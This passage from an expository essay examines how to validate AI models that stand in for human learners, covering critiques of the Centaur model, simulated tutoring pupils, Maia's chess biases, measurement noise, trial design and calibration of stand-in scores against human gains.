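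Centaur made these predictions one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. Nobody has studied a new artifact yet, so no such record exists and a stand-in has to build on its own choices, which is much harder. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after 55 choices. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch if it plays by itself.

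Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both ways on three tasks:

- **Reversal.** One slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap after 50 choices. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted only weakly when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model, so this result says less about how closely Centaur resembles people.
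- **Exploration.** People try uncertain options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur's own play didn't show this effect, although the task was in its training data.
- **Card sorting.** Players work out a hidden sorting rule, which then changes without warning. This task wasn't in the training data. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

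The best reply to this criticism is in Binz and colleagues' original paper, in which Centaur also played by itself. On the exploration task, it earned about as much as people and was about as willing to explore. On another task, its strategies varied across runs much as people's strategies vary from person to person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts this second result as evidence that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour.

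The two results on exploration may be compatible. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better option as the game went on. A model can match people's averages without matching how their behaviour changes with experience, and a learnability score depends on that change.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. They altered the prompts in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and also when it was given a false instruction to always choose J. When the prompt contained only the person's earlier choices, it beat them on two.

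The false instruction is the weakest of these checks. The prompt still included the participant's real choices, which didn't follow the instruction, so a good predictor might be right to ignore it. Centaur's performance on the prompt with only earlier choices is better evidence that it gets part of its accuracy from participants' habits, such as repeating or alternating choices. But Centaur did significantly better with the full prompt in every comparison, so it also uses other information in that prompt.

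Other critics object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports wildly implausible behaviour after simple changes to an experiment. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, critics found that Centaur could recall lists of up to 64 digits perfectly, and that it either recalled a whole list or lost all of it. Most people manage about seven digits and forget a few at a time. A lesson of 64 unexplained facts might score well with a stand-in that had Centaur's memory.

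*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. The lack of mechanisms matters less for a stand-in than for a theory of the mind. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful although it doesn't model how proteins fold. A known mechanism would still give some reason to trust a stand-in on unfamiliar artifacts, where there are no human data to check it against.

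Live Science asked the researchers behind the *Nature* paper about a newer study's criticisms, but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* On the evidence so far, Centaur passes the prediction test for experiments like those it was trained on, has mixed results when it acts by itself, and hasn't been given the ranking test.

### Simulated pupils in real tutoring conversations

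*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* compares simulated pupils with real ones in much more detail. The researchers used about 1,900 online conversations in which a human tutor helped a middle-school pupil with a mathematics question. At each turn, a language model saw the real conversation so far and wrote the pupil's next reply. The researchers then compared this reply with what the pupil had written, using seven measures:

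- **Behaviour:** whether both replies were of the same type, such as giving an answer or asking for information, and how well the simulated reply predicted what the tutor said next.
- **Knowledge:** whether both replies were right or both wrong, whether they contained the same error, and whether they changed an estimate of the pupil's knowledge by a similar amount.
- **Language:** how similar the replies were in meaning, and how many words they shared.

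In the table, 1 is a perfect score. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompted replies, except in the "reasoning" column, where GPT-5 mini did. The fine-tuned model was a much smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Simple prompt | Prompt, reasoning | Prompt with leaked summary | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of reply | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
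| Both right or both wrong | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Same error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Similar change in knowledge | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Shared words | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Predicts tutor's next reply | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning beat ordinary prompting on every measure except whether the model's reply and the pupil's were both right or both wrong. Prompted models did well on that measure mainly because they usually answered correctly, as most real pupils did. Even with a leaked summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole conversation, including mistakes still to come, the model repeated the pupil's error only 19% of the time. Preference training, which rewarded replies that scored well on the measures, added little.

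Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics also judged 190 of the turns. They found the same error in 4% of cases with the simple prompt, 6% with preference training and 24% with the leaked summary.

These error scores are very low, but even a perfect simulation wouldn't score 1. Suppose pupils like this one answer correctly 70% of the time and make each of three errors 10% of the time. If the real pupil made one of these errors, a perfect simulation would make the same one only 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the highest possible score. For scoring lessons, getting the right mix of errors across a simulated class matters more than predicting each pupil's next mistake. But the fine-tuned models gave similar replies whichever pupil they were imitating, so they probably don't produce the right mix either.

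The knowledge scores, by contrast, look better than they are, because guessing already scores well above zero. A separate model estimates how much each reply changes the pupil's mastery of each skill, and the measure sorts these changes into five equal groups. Picking groups at random would score 0.6 on average, and always picking the middle one would score 0.7. The measure also covers only one reply at a time, so a high score wouldn't show that a simulated pupil learns at a human rate over a whole lesson.

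Another test is whether people can tell simulated learners from real ones, as in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. The review that found no validation in almost half of the studies from 2010 to 2019 proposed making a test of this kind the standard for all simulated learners. Such a test can be applied to any subject and any kind of model, but the result depends on what the judges see. Most of the programs Keramati and colleagues generated passed for students' work, even though the errors in them were less varied than real students' errors. A judge who sees one program at a time can't notice this difference.

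A Turing-like test for a learning model should show judges a lesson and a whole class's answers before and after it. The test could rule out the kind of retained knowledge found in Maia-2 only if some of the lessons were so poor that real pupils learned nothing from them.

### Maia in positions that people rarely reach

A machine's strategy may lead to positions unlike those in a stand-in's training data. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) faced this problem in *Modeling the Centaur* when they paired Maia with the chess engine Leela. Leela chose some of the team's moves, so Maia could end up in positions that rarely arise in games between two people. (The "centaur" in the title is a team of a person and a chess program, not the language model of that name.)

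The researchers therefore checked whether Maia still had biases that an earlier book on overlooked chess moves had described in human players. They let the team play against Stockfish, choosing at random whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, and compared 10,000 pairs of conflicting suggestions:

| Human bias | Did Maia show it more than Leela? |
|---|---|
| Preferring captures and checks | Yes |
| Castling and developing pieces, as chess clubs teach | Yes |
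| Avoiding moves at the sides of the board | Yes |
| Avoiding backward moves | No |

Maia kept most of the biases but not all. This is encouraging, but Shoresh and Loewenstein compared Maia with an engine, not with people. If Leela captured a piece in 20% of these positions, people in 25% and Maia in 40%, Maia would show the expected bias and still be a poor guide to how people play. They also didn't measure how unusual the positions were. A stronger test would take positions from the machine's own games, ask people of the right rating for their moves, and compare Maia's accuracy on those positions with its accuracy in ordinary games.

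### Why a good stand-in can look mediocre

The ranking test compares a stand-in's scores with people's measured gains across many artifacts. Measured gains are noisy, because people have off days and some happen to get easier questions. The noise lowers the correlation even if the stand-in is excellent:

**observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of human gains × reliability of the stand-in's scores)**

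Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between artifacts. Suppose the true correlation between the stand-in's scores and human gains is 0.8. If the stand-in always gives an artifact the same score and the human gains have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57.

Testing more people on each artifact reduces the problem. Suppose that artifacts' real gains have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that individual people's measured gains vary around them with a standard deviation of 20:

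| People per artifact | Reliability of average gain | Observed correlation, if the true one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Researchers can also correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. To estimate the reliability, they can split the people who studied each artifact into two random halves and correlate the halves' average gains across artifacts. A correlation of 0.33 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.5 for the whole group. If this estimate is wrong, the corrected correlation will be wrong too. For example, researchers who underestimated the reliability as 0.3 would correct an observed correlation of 0.57 to 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

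The number of artifacts matters too. With 20 artifacts, an observed correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.81, so the stand-in could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 artifacts, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.69.

Testing only artifacts that the stand-in scored highly would also make it look worse than it is. If the true correlation is 0.8 across all artifacts, it falls to about 0.48 among the top-scoring tenth, because their scores are so similar. A fair test needs low-scoring artifacts as well.

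### Accepted, rejected and control artifacts

Koedinger and colleagues consider a randomized experiment with people the most reliable way to check whether a simulated learner can judge teaching methods. For a stand-in that filters artifacts, the decisive experiment would work like this:

1. The stand-in scores a large pool of artifacts, and the researchers fix the cut-off for accepting one before they test anybody.
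2. They draw artifacts at random from those it accepted and those it rejected. Comparing only the very best with the very worst would exaggerate its accuracy.
3. They randomly assign people from the reference group to study accepted artifacts, rejected artifacts or a control set, such as the best existing lessons, for the same length of time.
4. Everyone takes a test beforehand and another on unseen cases after a delay of, say, a week. The people marking the tests don't know who studied what.

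The comparison between accepted and rejected artifacts tests the stand-in, while the comparison with the control set shows whether the accepted artifacts are worth using. With invented gains in percentage points, the results might be:

| Explanation | Accepted | Rejected | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stand-in selects well | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| The artifacts are good, but the stand-in can't rank them | 12 | 12 | 5 |
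| People improve only through practice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The stand-in ranks artifacts backwards | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The trial with four grandmasters measured only accepted concepts, so it couldn't tell the first two explanations apart.

If individual gains have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point difference in the first row. A 5-point difference would take about 250 per group. Each group also needs many different artifacts. With only one per group, a difference might reflect those two artifacts rather than the stand-in's judgment in general.

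Several existing studies come close to this design:

- **The ACT-R practice schedule.** An experiment with people confirmed the simulated result, but it tested only one prediction about memorizing facts.
- **Tips for the virtual kitchen.** These experiments randomized people to different tips, but the comparison tips came from rival methods and not from the algorithm's own rejects.
- **The fractions tutor.** The experiment with real students showed that such a test can catch a student model's bad prediction.
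- **Blocked and interleaved fractions.** MacLellan's agents picked the right order, but only after the human results were in.

None of these compared accepted, rejected and control artifacts in one experiment.

### Whether validation cancels the saving

Researchers who use a stand-in still have to test people, but they can test fewer because they don't have to test every artifact. Testing 10,000 artifacts on 25 people each would take 250,000 people. With 1,000 people, they could test 40 artifacts from across the range of the stand-in's scores on 25 people each, then use the results to calibrate the scores of the other 9,960.

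The simplest calibration is a straight line:

**expected human gain = a + b × stand-in's score**

Suppose artifacts that score 10 points teach people 4 points on average, and those that score 30 teach them 10. The line has a = 1 and b = 0.3, so an untested artifact that scores 20 has an expected gain of 7. Noise in the human gains makes the slope b less certain but doesn't bias it, so even a fairly noisy experiment is useful. With 40 artifacts and an observed correlation of 0.57, the 95% confidence interval for b would be the estimate plus or minus nearly half its value. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 200 artifacts, five to each, would make the estimate slightly more precise and cover a wider variety of artifacts.

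Calibration can correct exaggerated scores, such as those of MacLellan's agents, but not a bad ranking, because a line with a positive slope leaves the artifacts in the same order. If the slope is close to zero, the stand-in is useless for these artifacts, but researchers have learned this from 1,000 people instead of 250,000.

The reduction in human testing also depends on new artifacts and learners resembling the ones already tested. A calibration based on puzzles about forks may not hold for AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices, and one based on club players may not hold for grandmasters. A calibration may also fail once a generator starts optimizing for the score. Researchers can check for these failures by testing a few random artifacts from each new batch on people. If the measured gains drift away from the calibration line, they need a new human sample before they can trust the scores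 again.
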